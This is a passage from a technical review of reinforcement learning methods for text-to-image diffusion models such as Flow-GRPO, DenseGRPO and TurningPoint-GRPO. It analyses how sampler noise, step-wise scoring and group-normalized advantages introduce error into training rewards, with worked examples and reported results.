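On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-CPS's lead over Flow-GRPO shrinks from 0.43 at 10 steps to 0.06 at 30. The noise formula predicts this, since shorter steps leave less excess noise to correct. The 10-step runs also had three times as many updates, which may have widened the gap. But in a separate series of runs on PickScore alone, Zou and colleagues gave every run 3,000 updates, and Flow-GRPO's score still dropped sharply at low step counts, which is the best evidence that the excess noise itself harms training.

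The benefit was less clear on metrics outside the training reward. In the 10-step runs, ImageReward was slightly higher for Flow-GRPO (1.627) than for Flow-CPS (1.607), while an aesthetics score was higher for Flow-CPS. In a separate GenEval test, the two scored 0.969 and 0.972, close to a tie, as Wang and Yu also found. Zou and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, so small differences could be chance. Neither study included human ratings of the images, and Wang and Yu caution that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better picture, since trained models often crowd their images with detail.

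On FLUX.2 Klein, a newer model, Flow-CPS finished below Flow-GRPO. Zou and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they prove that Flow-CPS has a bias of its own. The predicted image $\hat{x}_0$ is an average over possible images, so it varies less than the images themselves. The predicted noise $\hat{x}_1$ is also an average and varies less than real noise. Flow-CPS calculates the total noise level as if $\hat{x}_1$ were full-strength noise, which is exact only when a single image is possible. Otherwise, it gives the next state too little variation.

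In an example where half the points lie on an inner ring and half on an outer ring, Flow-CPS puts too few points on the outer ring, even with 1,280 steps. Flow-GRPO's update adds too much noise in long steps, but with a perfect network it approaches the right distribution as the steps get shorter.

PRECISE holds $\hat{x}_0$ fixed during a step and solves the SDE exactly under that assumption. With $t'=t-h$, the result is

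$$x_{t'} = (1-t')\hat{x}_0 + t'\rho\,\hat{x}_1 + t'\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\epsilon, \qquad \rho=\left(\frac{t'(1-t)}{t(1-t')}\right)^{\eta^2/2}.$$

Here too the squared noise weights sum to the scheduled $t'^2$, so the update has the same form as in Flow-CPS. The two methods differ in the share of noise that each step replaces. In PRECISE, $\rho$ approaches 1 as steps get shorter, so a short step replaces only a little noise. Flow-CPS replaces the same share at every step, however short, so taking more steps replaces the noise more often, and each replacement loses some variation.

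Zou and colleagues also measured single-step error on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using 400 substeps as the reference. The average error was 0.485 for Flow-GRPO's kind of update and 0.048 for PRECISE. They set $\eta=1.5$ for both, about twice Flow-GRPO's default, so the error in an ordinary Flow-GRPO run is smaller than 0.485. The measurements still show that the problem occurs with a real network.

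### Stochastic training images and deterministic final images

During training, the reward model scores images from the SDE sampler, but users normally get images from the ODE sampler. Removing the grain makes the two kinds of image more alike but not equivalent. As Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, the SDE matches the ODE only if the network's output is consistent with the distribution of states at every time. Ordinary training produces that consistency, but reinforcement learning does nothing to preserve the consistency because it rewards only the finished image. After fine-tuning, the two samplers can therefore produce different distributions even with infinitely short steps.

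Sheng and colleagues define the reward gap as the difference between the average scores of stochastic and deterministic images from the same fine-tuned model. They prove that the gap has a limit, and that when the noise is strong, this limit grows no faster than the square of the noise strength. The limit depends on constants that are unknown for real generators, so it can't be calculated for a model such as FLUX.1-dev.

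Their measurements give a better idea of its size. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO, an older reinforcement learning method for diffusion models, using a sampler that preserves the noise level and adds noise at least twice as strong as Flow-GRPO's default on the same scale. After 200 updates with ImageReward as the reward, at their middle noise setting, the stochastic images had an average ImageReward score of 1.03 and the deterministic ones 0.92, compared with 0.32 for the untrained model. The stochastic images scored higher on almost every metric and setting they tried.

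So randomness in the sampler does not by itself lower scores. It may even raise them, perhaps because fresh noise lets later steps correct earlier errors. This fits Wang and Yu's account, which attributes the problem to noise beyond what the schedule specifies.

In a longer run trained on PickScore, the gap in ImageReward fell from 0.160 before training to 0.020 after 1,400 updates. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the gap narrows as image quality improves, but the gap in PickScore moved between about 0.09 and 0.18 without a steady decline. When the run collapsed soon afterward, the two gaps jumped to 0.564 and 0.907. In theory an untrained model should have no gap, so the finite number of sampling steps or errors in the network must have produced the 0.160 measured before training.

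When FLUX.1 was trained with MixGRPO, which adds noise only in part of the trajectory, the gap stayed close to zero. The deterministic images scored higher on ImageReward at the stronger of the two noise settings.

We can't tell much from an average gap about how images rank within a group, just as we can't from a shared shift caused by coarse steps. Training depends instead on whether the changes that raise stochastic scores also raise deterministic ones, and in these experiments they did. For example, training on PickScore at the middle setting raised the deterministic score from 20.69 to 21.17 in 200 updates.

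MixGRPO and the sampler of Zhou and colleagues reduce the grain in another way, by finishing with ODE steps after the random ones. If the noisy state could have come from only one image, those steps would shrink any excess noise to zero. In practice it could have come from many, and the network may treat some of the excess as detail and turn it into texture, which the reward model then scores as part of the picture.

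## How scores read from partly denoised images go wrong

Flow-GRPO scores only the finished image and gives every denoising step the same advantage. Several later methods also score partly denoised images to find out which steps helped or harmed the result. These scores are less reliable than the final one because the sampler has not yet produced a finished image.

### Why a single final score is too blunt

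A good final score also reinforces steps that made the image worse, as Zhou and colleagues point out. Savani and colleagues give the example of a wrong object color that later steps correct. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) plots two real ten-step trajectories in which the score falls at the fifth step but the final image scores high.

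Large shapes in natural images have a much stronger signal than fine texture, so they emerge from the noise first. Early denoising steps therefore mostly determine the layout, and late steps the texture. A single advantage for the whole trajectory can't separate the contributions of layout and texture to the score.

Common reward models are trained on clean images, so they can't score a noisy state directly. Developers have to either train a new reward model on noisy latents or turn the state into an image first.

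### Two ways to finish a noisy state

The way to score a partly denoised image that takes the least compute is to score $\hat{x}_0$, the network's current estimate of the finished image. This one-step prediction is calculated from the velocity, which the sampler has already computed, so it needs no further pass through the network.

Because that estimate is an average over possible images, it can be a bad picture even when all of them are good. Suppose a state could become a cat facing left or a cat facing right. Both finished pictures would score well, but their average is a smear with two faint heads. In symbols,

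$$R\big(\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]\big) \neq \mathbb{E}\big[R(x_0)\mid x_t\big].$$

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that one-step predictions are often inaccurate at high noise levels.

The other way is to run the ODE sampler for several steps from the noisy state. Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, take all the steps that remain in the schedule, as do Tong and colleagues. Savani and colleagues take five steps from every state by default. A one-step prediction is the same procedure with a single step, so the choice is one of denoising granularity. For a sampler with ten evenly spaced steps, it works out as follows:

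| How the sampler finishes | Step length from $t=0.9$ | Step length from $t=0.2$ | Extra network passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Five steps | 0.18 | 0.04 | 50 |
| All remaining steps | 0.10 | 0.10 | 55 |

Generating the image itself takes only ten passes. Every extra picture also has to go through the decoder and the reward model.

Taking all the remaining steps takes about as much computation as taking five, and it makes successive scores easier to compare. The pictures from two neighboring states have then each had ten steps of equal length, and they differ only in whether one of those steps was random or deterministic. With a fixed number of remaining steps, each step gets shorter as $t$ falls, so the score can rise from one state to the next simply because the picture is less blurred.

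The ODE finishes a noisy state as one image, and that image's score need not equal the average score of the images the SDE sampler could produce from the same state. Tong and colleagues therefore go too far when they interpret the ODE finish as an average over those images. Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAST*, estimate the average score directly by finishing each noisy state 16 times, which cuts the random error to a quarter if the finishes vary independently. They do this once, on 80 prompts, to decide how much weight each reward should get at each step.

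### Subtracting one uncertain score from another

Let $R_t$ be the score of the picture finished from state $x_t$. Deng and colleagues and Savani and colleagues both reward a step by the change in this score:

$$\Delta R_t = R_{t-h} - R_t.$$

These step rewards add up to the score of the final image minus the score of the image finished from the starting noise. Now write each score as a true value plus an error $e_t$. The error in the step reward is $e_{t-h}-e_t$, and its variance is

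$$\text{Var}(e_{t-h}) + \text{Var}(e_t) - 2\,\text{Cov}(e_{t-h}, e_t).$$

If the errors in the two scores each have standard deviation $s$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the error in the difference has variance $2s^2(1-\rho)$. This is twice the variance of a single score's error when the errors are uncorrelated, but a correlation above 0.5 makes the difference more accurate than either score. Some correlation is likely because neighboring states lead to similar pictures, so a reward model that overrates dark backgrounds, for example, will overrate both. But when the pictures are very similar, the true gain is usually small too.

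An invented example shows how easily error can swamp the gain. Each of ten steps contributes a true gain that varies within the group with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.10. All of these are normally distributed, the gains are independent, and everything is measured relative to the group's mean. The table shows how often the signal for one step has the wrong sign:

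| Signal used for the step | Wrong sign |
|---|---|
| Final score, as in Flow-GRPO | 41% |
| Step reward, unrelated errors | 39% |
| Step reward, errors correlated at 0.5 | 35% |
| Step reward, errors correlated at 0.9 | 23% |
| Step reward, unrelated errors twice as large | 44% |

The final score is a weak guide to any one step because the other nine steps also affect it. Step rewards are a much better guide only if the errors mostly cancel, and they are worse than the final score if the partly denoised images are finished too coarsely.

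An error in $R_t$ also shifts credit between neighboring steps. If the score is too low, the step that led to $x_t$ gets too little reward, and the next step gets too much by the same amount.

A method can avoid the subtraction by using $R_{t-h}$ alone as the reward for the step. Deng and colleagues tried this with PickScore, and it also beat Flow-GRPO. This reward contains only one score error, but it includes the random variation from all the earlier steps. Zhou and colleagues' sampler, Singular Stochastic Sampling, adds noise at only one step, so all images in a group share the state before that step, which removes the earlier variation as well.

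### Score curves that dip and cross

Savani and colleagues plot PickScore along two trajectories for the same prompt. One curve dips at $t=0.86$ and recovers, while the other drops sharply at $t=0.71$, and they cross before ending at nearly the same score. They interpret the dips as poor steps that Flow-GRPO would fail to penalize. They may be right, but a single score that was too low would produce the same dip and recovery. Completing the denoising from the same states in smaller steps, or several times with fresh noise, would help distinguish poor steps from scoring errors.

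Tong and colleagues take all the remaining ODE steps, but they also find score curves that go up and down. They give special treatment to what they call turning points. In a trajectory that improves overall, a turning point is a step that raises the score just after another step lowered it, provided the final image also scores above the state where the turn began. In a trajectory that gets worse overall, the directions are reversed.

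At a turning point, TurningPoint-GRPO replaces the step reward with the whole change in reward from that state to the final image, $R_0 - R_t$, so that the step also gets credit for the improvement that follows it. A stricter version does this only where the whole change is larger than the step's own change and has the same sign. The first step has no predecessor, so it qualifies if its change agrees with the overall trend. The method also keeps equal numbers of positive and negative replacements in each batch so that neither kind dominates the update.

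Because the rule uses only the signs of score changes, it needs no tuned threshold, but a tiny error can create a turning point. If the scores along a trajectory were only independent random errors, about 30% of the steps, excluding those at the two ends, would meet the looser definition. The same error also enters the reward, $R_0-R_t$. In an improving trajectory, an $R_t$ that is too low can both create the turning point and inflate the reward.

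Tong and colleagues count a steady 4 to 6 turning points per 36 samples during training, and show that turning points receive different average rewards from other steps. We can't tell from either result how many of these turning points are real, because the rule selects steps by their scores. Tong and colleagues also don't test their step rewards without the turning-point rule, so we don't know how much the rule contributes to their results.

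### What the finer credit achieved

Both groups trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with ten steps and tested it with 40. Deng and colleagues also adapted *CoCA* (2025), which divides the final score among the steps according to how far each one moves the latent toward its final state. That method never scores an unfinished picture. These are the scores on the reward used in training, with the looser version of TurningPoint-GRPO:

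| Study and method | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues: Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 0.92 | 23.31 |
| Deng and colleagues: CoCA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 23.63 |
| Deng and colleagues: DenseGRPO | 0.97 | 0.95 | 24.64 |
| Tong and colleagues: Flow-GRPO | 0.967 | 0.958 | 24.02 |
| Tong and colleagues: TurningPoint-GRPO | 0.971 | 0.972 | 24.73 |

PickScore improved most in both studies, and both also report better PickScore training curves than Flow-GRPO's on FLUX.1-dev. The two studies are not directly comparable, partly because Tong and colleagues used a KL penalty one hundredth as strong as DenseGRPO's in the PickScore runs. TurningPoint-GRPO beat their Flow-GRPO baseline by 0.71, while DenseGRPO beat its own, weaker baseline by 1.33.

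DenseGRPO also changes the sampler's noise. At Flow-GRPO's default noise setting, every trajectory that Deng and colleagues plotted had a negative step reward at the second-to-last step, meaning that the random step made the picture worse than a deterministic step would have. This is consistent with the excess noise that Flow-GRPO's sampler leaves behind. Deng and colleagues therefore set the noise separately for each step, raising it where positive and negative rewards are balanced and lowering it elsewhere. DenseGRPO still beat Flow-GRPO without this change, so the step rewards themselves seem to help.

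The gains did not always carry over to other metrics. After training on PickScore, DenseGRPO scored higher than Flow-GRPO on ImageReward (1.41 against 1.28) but lower on DeQA, a measure of image quality (4.06 against 4.22). After training on GenEval, it scored 3.83 on DeQA, below both Flow-GRPO (4.01) and the untrained model (4.07). Better credit for each step does not correct a consistent bias in the scorer, and Deng and colleagues suggest that a more precise learning signal may make it easier to overfit the reward model.

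Savani and colleagues trained the same generator on PickScore, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. Their method learned faster than Flow-GRPO in all four of their main settings and ended with visibly higher scores in three. It still learned faster when both methods used their cleaner sampler. When they trained on PickScore and tested on GenEval with guidance, which pushes the image toward the prompt, their method scored 0.71 and Flow-GRPO scored 0.68. Without guidance, both scored 0.60.

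### How many steps the finish needs

Deng and colleagues compared denoising the partly denoised image in one step, two steps or all remaining steps before scoring it with PickScore. More steps gave better results, and the one-step version did worse than Flow-GRPO, which doesn't reward individual steps. This is the clearest evidence that errors from using too few steps to finish the image can cancel out the benefit of rewarding each step separately. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes DenseGRPO as using a single-step prediction, but that is the version that did worse than Flow-GRPO. Twenty training updates took 11 GPU hours with one step, 13 with two and 19 with all remaining steps, but using all remaining steps still gave better results for the same training time.

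Savani and colleagues say in their main text that one to three steps give noisy scores and weaken training, but their appendix compares two, five and eight steps and finds almost no difference. That comparison conflicts with the finding that going beyond two steps helps. It doesn't contradict DenseGRPO's worst result, because it did not test a single step.

The two methods may disagree because they scale rewards differently. DenseGRPO divides rewards by the within-group spread at each step separately, which enlarges small, noisy differences late in denoising. Savani and colleagues divide by a single spread computed over all steps, so late steps with small gains have less influence. When they tried scaling each step separately, training took longer to reach a similar final reward.

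TurningPoint-GRPO makes each update much slower. With PickScore, an iteration took 24.4 seconds, compared with 13.7 for Flow-GRPO, and with UnifiedReward it took 136.1 seconds instead of 56.0. But it reportedly converged 20 to 40% sooner in real time because it needed fewer updates. It also stayed ahead of Flow-GRPO on PickScore for equal training time.

One-step predictions can work in a different kind of sampler. In *Know Your Step*, Yue, Ye and colleagues (2026) generate each training image through four one-step predictions. After each prediction except the last, they add fresh noise to the predicted image and predict again. They score every prediction after the first, and compare the scores themselves rather than the differences between them.

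When FLUX.1-dev was trained on PickScore and CLIP Score, scoring only the last prediction gave a PickScore of 21.77, while scoring three predictions gave 22.46. DenseGRPO reached 22.09 with the same number of sampling steps and took 225 seconds per iteration instead of 116. The generator was meant to work in four to eight steps, so a quick prediction is closer to what users will see. Using each score directly also avoids the doubled error that comes from subtracting one score from another.

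### Whether anyone has measured the error

Deng and colleagues checked their scores by plotting the PickScore of each finished state next to that of the trajectory's final image. The scores were close, and the images kept the same order at every step. This supports the scores much more than the differences between them, which DenseGRPO trains on. If every state scores about the same as the final image, the true differences must be small, and a small error could outweigh them.

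*Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores of predicted clean images with the scores of images that SD-Turbo, a fast generator, produces in the same number of steps. The averages differed by less than the standard deviation of the scores. But averages don't show the errors for individual images, and the standard deviation across images is a loose limit because the gain from one step may be far smaller.

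*Learning to Credit the Right Steps* (2026) compares a proxy for each step's contribution with the measured change in score at that step. The two have a correlation of 0.91 and rank 84% of pairs of steps in the same order. But the test treats the measured change as correct, so it can't detect errors in the measurement. Some of the agreement may also come from differences between early and late steps that all trajectories share.

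Chen and colleagues come closest to separating signal from error because they average scores over many completed versions of an image. They added noise to pictures from GPT Image 1.5, a stronger generator, and used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to finish them. The gains for GenEval, text rendering and ImageReward came mostly in the noisy early steps, while those for PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP Score were spread almost evenly across the steps. When they started from Stable Diffusion's own pictures instead, the estimates became much noisier, and the curves for PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP Score stayed close to zero.

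Savani and colleagues, by contrast, found that PickScore changed most in the earliest steps. The two studies measure different quantities, but part of those large early changes may come from the image looking more finished rather than from the steps improving the picture. Chen and colleagues' curves are averages over prompts, so they don't give the error of a single step reward within a GRPO group, and none of these studies reports that error.

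## How errors in scores pass into group-relative advantages

Coarse steps, leftover grain and unfinished pictures all shift scores. Converting the scores into advantages removes some of these errors completely and amplifies others.

### Four images scored twice

In this invented example, a group has four images, and the reward model scores each one after a fine finish and again after a coarse finish:

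| Image | Fine score | Fine advantage | Coarse score | Coarse advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.312 | +1.39 | 0.296 | +0.82 |
| B | 0.308 | +0.28 | 0.291 | −0.54 |
| C | 0.306 | −0.28 | 0.297 | +1.09 |
| D | 0.302 | −1.39 | 0.288 | −1.36 |

The group's mean falls from 0.307 to 0.293. This shared drop cancels when the mean is subtracted, but the individual scores fall by different amounts: 0.016, 0.017, 0.009 and 0.014. Image C's score falls the least, perhaps because the image has little texture to lose, and it moves from third place to first. Image B drops from just above the mean to below it.

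To see what this does to the update, write $g_i$ for the direction in which the network's weights must move to make image $i$ more likely. Before clipping takes effect, the update is a quarter of

$$1.39\,g_A + 0.28\,g_B - 0.28\,g_C - 1.39\,g_D \quad\text{(fine)},$$
$$0.82\,g_A - 0.54\,g_B + 1.09\,g_C - 1.36\,g_D \quad\text{(coarse)}.$$

With coarse scores, training reinforces C more than any other image, although C is below average on the fine scores. Training also discourages B, which it should have reinforced slightly. If the method copies an image's advantage to all its denoising steps, every step that led to B or C gets an advantage with the wrong sign.

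The coarse update isn't worthless, because it still favors A and discourages D. If the four directions $g_i$ are equally long and at right angles to one another, the cosine of the angle between the two updates equals the correlation between the two sets of scores. That is 0.64 here, or an angle of about 50 degrees. (Right angles are an idealization. Images for the same prompt have something in common, so their directions probably overlap.)

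An error in one image's score can also flip the sign of another's advantage. Suppose the fine scores are right except that the reward model takes another 0.020 off D's score, making it 0.282. The advantages become 0.85, 0.51, 0.34 and −1.70. C's advantage is now positive, although its score hasn't changed, because D's lower score reduces the mean. This effect is larger in a group of four than in Flow-GRPO's groups of 24, where an error in one score moves the mean by only a twenty-fourth of the error.

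### How often errors reverse the order

Suppose two images have true scores that differ by $d$, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. The measured difference then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so the images swap order with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap half as large as the error's standard deviation gives 36%, an equal gap gives 24%, a gap twice as large gives 8%, and one three times as large gives 2%.

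In the four-image example, the uneven losses suggest that $s$ is about 0.0036. With errors of that size, B and C, which are 0.002 apart, would swap order 35% of the time, while A and D, which are 0.010 apart, would do so only 2% of the time. So most reversals happen between images of nearly equal quality, where choosing the wrong one does the least harm.

For a whole group, let $\sigma_q$ be the standard deviation of the true scores. The correlation between measured score and quality is the square root of the quality variance divided by the total variance:

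$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+s^2}}.$$

In a large group with normally distributed quality, an advantage has the wrong sign with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. Under the same idealization about the $g_i$ as before, error accounts for a share $1-\rho^2$ of the update's squared length:

| Error $s$ relative to quality spread $\sigma_q$ | Correlation $\rho$ | Advantages with the wrong sign | Share of the update due to error |
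|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.89 | 15% | 20% |
| Equal | 0.71 | 25% | 50% |
| Double | 0.45 | 35% | 80% |
| Triple | 0.32 | 40% | 90% |

These figures assume that the error is unrelated to quality, which may be too optimistic for coarse steps. If people like the texture that those steps remove, the better images tend to lose more. The error then shrinks the real gaps as well as adding noise to them, so more pairs swap order than the formula predicts.

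One can estimate $\rho$ by scoring the same group after two different finishes. If the two errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals $\rho^2$. The 0.64 in the four-image example would then give $\rho = 0.80$. This estimate is likely to be too high, because the same reward model scores both finishes, and any bias the two sets of scores share counts as quality.

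*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare measurement of how much of the advantage is incidental, using language models that learn to recommend films, books and music from Reddit threads. In the standard method, each training example pairs a request with one person's reply, and the reward checks which of the titles the model recommends appear in that reply. All eight lists in a group are scored against the same reply, much as all images in a group may get the same number of denoising steps. A different reply would have favored different lists.

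The choice of reply accounted for 85% of the variance of the advantages for films, 66% for books and 79% for music. If all the remaining variance reflected quality, the correlation between advantage and quality for films would be only about 0.39. Even with a learning signal made up mostly of error, training improved the smallest model. Its recall, the share of a person's suggestions that appeared in its list of 20, rose from 15.4% to 21.0% over 2,000 steps.

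### The illusory advantage

Wang and colleagues trace reward hacking to what they call an illusory advantage. Images for the same prompt look alike, so a reward model gives them nearly the same score. GRPO divides the small differences by an equally small standard deviation, which turns them into large advantages. Training then reinforces trivial features that happen to raise the score.

They support this with a short derivation. Let $\Delta r_i$ be image $i$'s score minus the group's mean and $\sigma_r$ the within-group spread. The advantage is $\Delta r_i/\sigma_r$, and since $\sigma_r$ is the same for the whole group, it can move outside the sum:

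$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{\sigma_r}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \nabla_\theta\big(r_t^i(\theta)\,\Delta r_i\big)\Big].$$

From this they conclude that the size of the gradient is proportional to $1/\sigma_r$. As evidence, they report that HPSv2 scores vary less within a group than UnifiedReward scores do, and that the model trained on HPSv2 deteriorated sooner. Its pictures were severely oversaturated from around step 160, while the reward kept rising.

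The algebra is correct, but the conclusion would follow only if $\Delta r_i$ stayed fixed while $\sigma_r$ shrank. It can't, because $\sigma_r$ is the root mean square of the $\Delta r_i$. If all the differences become ten times smaller, so does the spread, and the advantages stay the same. In every group that isn't completely tied,

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i\left(\frac{\Delta r_i}{\sigma_r}\right)^2 = 1,$$

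so a near-tied group doesn't produce larger advantages than any other group. In practice they are slightly smaller, because implementations usually add a small constant to the spread to avoid dividing by zero.

For the same reason, the comparison between HPSv2 and UnifiedReward is weak evidence. The two models use different scales, and multiplying every HPSv2 score by 100 would make its spread far larger than UnifiedReward's without changing any advantage, apart from the effect of that small constant. The distortion depends on the size of the spread relative to the score error, and Wang and colleagues do not measure this ratio.

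Another of their experiments also counts against this explanation. They replaced each UnifiedReward score with a win rate, the share of the group's other images that an image outscores, and the drift toward dark pictures became much weaker. But eight images with different scores always have win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7, ..., 1, however close the scores are, so near-tied groups still keep their full weight. The improvement must have another cause, perhaps that win rates limit the influence of an outlying score.

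### Near-tied groups get too much weight

The illusory advantage describes a real problem, which is how groups are weighted. Dividing by the spread gives every group about the same influence on the update, even groups whose spread is mostly error.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, compare two groups of CLIP scores. One group is 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390, and the other is 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. Both get the same advantages: −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. If each score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.002, neighboring images whose true scores differ by 0.010 almost never swap places, while those whose true scores differ by 0.001 swap 36% of the time. The advantages don't reflect this difference in reliability.

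A second invented example shows how dividing by the spread can increase the share of error in an update. One group has a quality spread of 0.010 and another has 0.001, and the scores in both have an error of 0.003. Error makes up 8% of the squared length of the first group's contribution and 90% of the second's. Dividing by the spread makes the two contributions equally large, so 49% of the combined update is error. If the training procedure only subtracts the mean, the first group counts for more and the error share falls to 15%.

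That calculation assumes that the error is equally large in both groups, so that a wider spread reflects real differences. If leftover grain distorts some images' scores in one group but not in the other, the group with the grain will have the wider spread and less reliable advantages. Giving that group more weight would make the update worse.

It is less clear how common near-ties are. In their appendix, Sun and colleagues show sets of images for the same prompt with their CLIP and HPS-v2.1 scores, to illustrate how little these scores vary within a prompt. They conclude that the reward models fail to distinguish subtle differences. But the images may be about equally good, and a reward model whose scores span a narrow range can still rank images correctly. Testing whether the small score differences are meaningful would require scoring the same images repeatedly under different incidental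 conditions, or asking people to rank them.

Sun and colleagues also derive the expected advantage after normalization and find that it contains the factor $1/\sigma$, which they describe as an overestimate of the true advantage. If every group had the same spread, this factor would only rescale the whole update, much like changing the learning rate. When spreads differ, it changes the update's direction because it shifts weight from groups with wide spreads to groups with narrow ones.

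A wide spread can also be unrelated to whether an image fits the prompt. *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) examined a reward that needs no separate reward model. It is computed by adding noise to a finished image and measuring how accurately the generator can identify that noise. Within a group, this reward ranked a correct image above an incorrect one in 48% of pairs on GenEval and 51% on text rendering, where guessing would give 50%. It mostly gave higher scores to simple pictures, and its correlation with compressed file size was about −0.75.

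The advantage formula does not distinguish such a spread from a meaningful one. When Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on this reward, its GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.47 and its text accuracy from 0.63 to 0.45. The average file size of its GenEval pictures fell from 334 to 213 KiB, so the model had learned to make simpler pictures.

Their own reward compares how well the generator identifies the noise with and without the prompt. It ranked 60% of GenEval pairs and 63% of text pairs correctly, which would correspond to correlations of about 0.3 and 0.4 if quality and scores were normally distributed. These correlations are about as weak as the agreement described earlier between three-step previews and finished pictures. Yet training on this reward raised text accuracy to 0.70 and the GenEval score to 0.71.

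### Training on narrow and wide groups

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ExploreNet*, tested how much the spread of scores within a group matters. They generated 16 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium but trained on only 8 of them. In the low-spread run, they kept the eight images whose scores were closest together. In the high-spread run, they kept the four lowest-scoring and four highest-scoring images, and in a control run they chose eight at random. The reward was GenEval2, for which a vision-language model answers questions about the objects, counts, attributes and positions in each image.

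| Metric | Untrained | Low spread | Random | High spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval2 (training reward) | 0.238 | 0.258 | 0.386 | 0.465 |
| GenEval | 0.616 | 0.617 | 0.654 | 0.695 |
| ImageReward | 0.929 | 0.941 | 1.052 | 1.108 |
| HPS-v2.1 | 0.300 | 0.302 | 0.305 | 0.307 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.517 | 5.520 | 5.523 | 5.512 |

The low-spread run barely improved on the untrained model. If small spreads made gradients large, this run should have changed the model most, for better or worse. The result better fits the weighting explanation, in which the advantages were as large as in the other runs but carried less information. The result also doesn't depend on whether the code divided by each group's spread or the whole batch's, because every group in this run had a small spread.

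The high-spread run probably did best because extreme scores are a more reliable guide to which images are better. Suppose half the variance in a group is error. Two images whose scores are 3 within-group spreads apart then differ in quality by 1.5 spreads on average, while two images 0.2 apart differ by 0.1. The uncertainty in the quality difference is the same for both pairs, so it is much clearer which image is better in the first pair.

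But we can't tell from the experiment how much of the low-spread run's failure came from error, because the model would learn little from eight images of nearly equal quality even if their scores were perfect. Each condition also had only one training run. GenEval2 mainly measures content, so the results may not carry over to a scorer sensitive to texture.

The same group also generated 48 images per prompt and trained on the 24 with the greatest spread. The GenEval2 score rose to 0.555, compared with 0.498 for ordinary Flow-GRPO with 24 images, but HPS-v2.1 fell slightly, from 0.301 to 0.296. A wider spread seems to help the model learn whatever the reward measures, which isn't necessarily what people prefer.

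Making the images in a group more varied doesn't guarantee a more useful group. In one paper, roughly doubling the variance of the sampler noise everywhere in the latent lowered the GenEval2 score to 0.437. The paper's own method, which learns where in the latent to put the noise, reached 0.567 with the same average noise variance.

### Distortion without any score error

Dividing by the spread can change the direction of the update even when every score is exact. Yang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GradAlign*, prove this with a small counterexample. A model chooses among three outputs with equal probability, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. The average reward is 4/3, so the gradient of the expected reward makes the first two outputs less likely and the third more likely. In terms of the three numbers that control the probabilities, it is

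$$\frac{1}{9}(-4,\,-1,\,5).$$

Now let GRPO train on groups of two. When the two rewards differ, the normalized advantages are always +1 and −1, so a win of 3 over 1 counts as much as a win of 1 over 0. The middle output wins against one alternative and loses to the other, and its expected change is zero:

$$\frac{1}{9}(-2,\,0,\,2).$$

The angle between the two directions is only about 11 degrees, but unequal probabilities can reverse the sign of an output's update. Suppose the model generates the three outputs with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The average reward is 1.10, which is above the middle output's reward, so the exact gradient makes that output less likely. Normalized GRPO makes it more likely, because the output with a lower reward appears more often (40%) than the one with a higher reward (25%).

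The distortion is most extreme in groups of two. As groups grow, the spread of scores for a given prompt settles near a fixed value, so dividing by it only rescales that prompt's contribution. With 24 images per group, the distortion within a prompt should therefore be small, but prompts with different spreads still get the wrong relative weights.

Subtracting the mean doesn't cause this problem. Yang and colleagues show that including an image's own score in the mean is equivalent to subtracting the mean score of the other images and multiplying the result by $1-1/G$, where $G$ is the number of images in the group. For a group of 24, this makes the expected update about 4% smaller but doesn't change its direction.

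They also prove that with pass-or-fail rewards, the expected normalized gradient for each prompt points in the same direction as the gradient of its success rate, though its length differs. In large groups, the multiplier approaches $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a prompt with success rate $p$, so a prompt that succeeds 5% of the time gets 2.3 times the multiplier of one that succeeds half the time. Because the combined update sums the gradients of many prompts, these unequal multipliers can still change its direction.

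This guarantee doesn't cover learned scores such as HPS-v2.1 or PickScore, which take many values. The recommender study by Li and colleagues shows why the number of possible values matters. With eight outputs and pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation of any group that isn't completely tied lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it can change a group's weight by a factor of at most 1.51.

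If the reward is instead the share of people who suggested a title, the spread can be much smaller. A title suggested by one person out of 40 can earn the same advantage as one suggested by all 40 if the other lists in its group score zero. In one run with such averaged rewards, training diverged after about 850 steps. A different model trained normally once the reward also controlled the length of the lists, so Li and colleagues regard this fortyfold amplification as a worst case. Learned image scores, like these averaged rewards, have no set minimum spread.

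### Group spread or batch spread in Flow-GRPO

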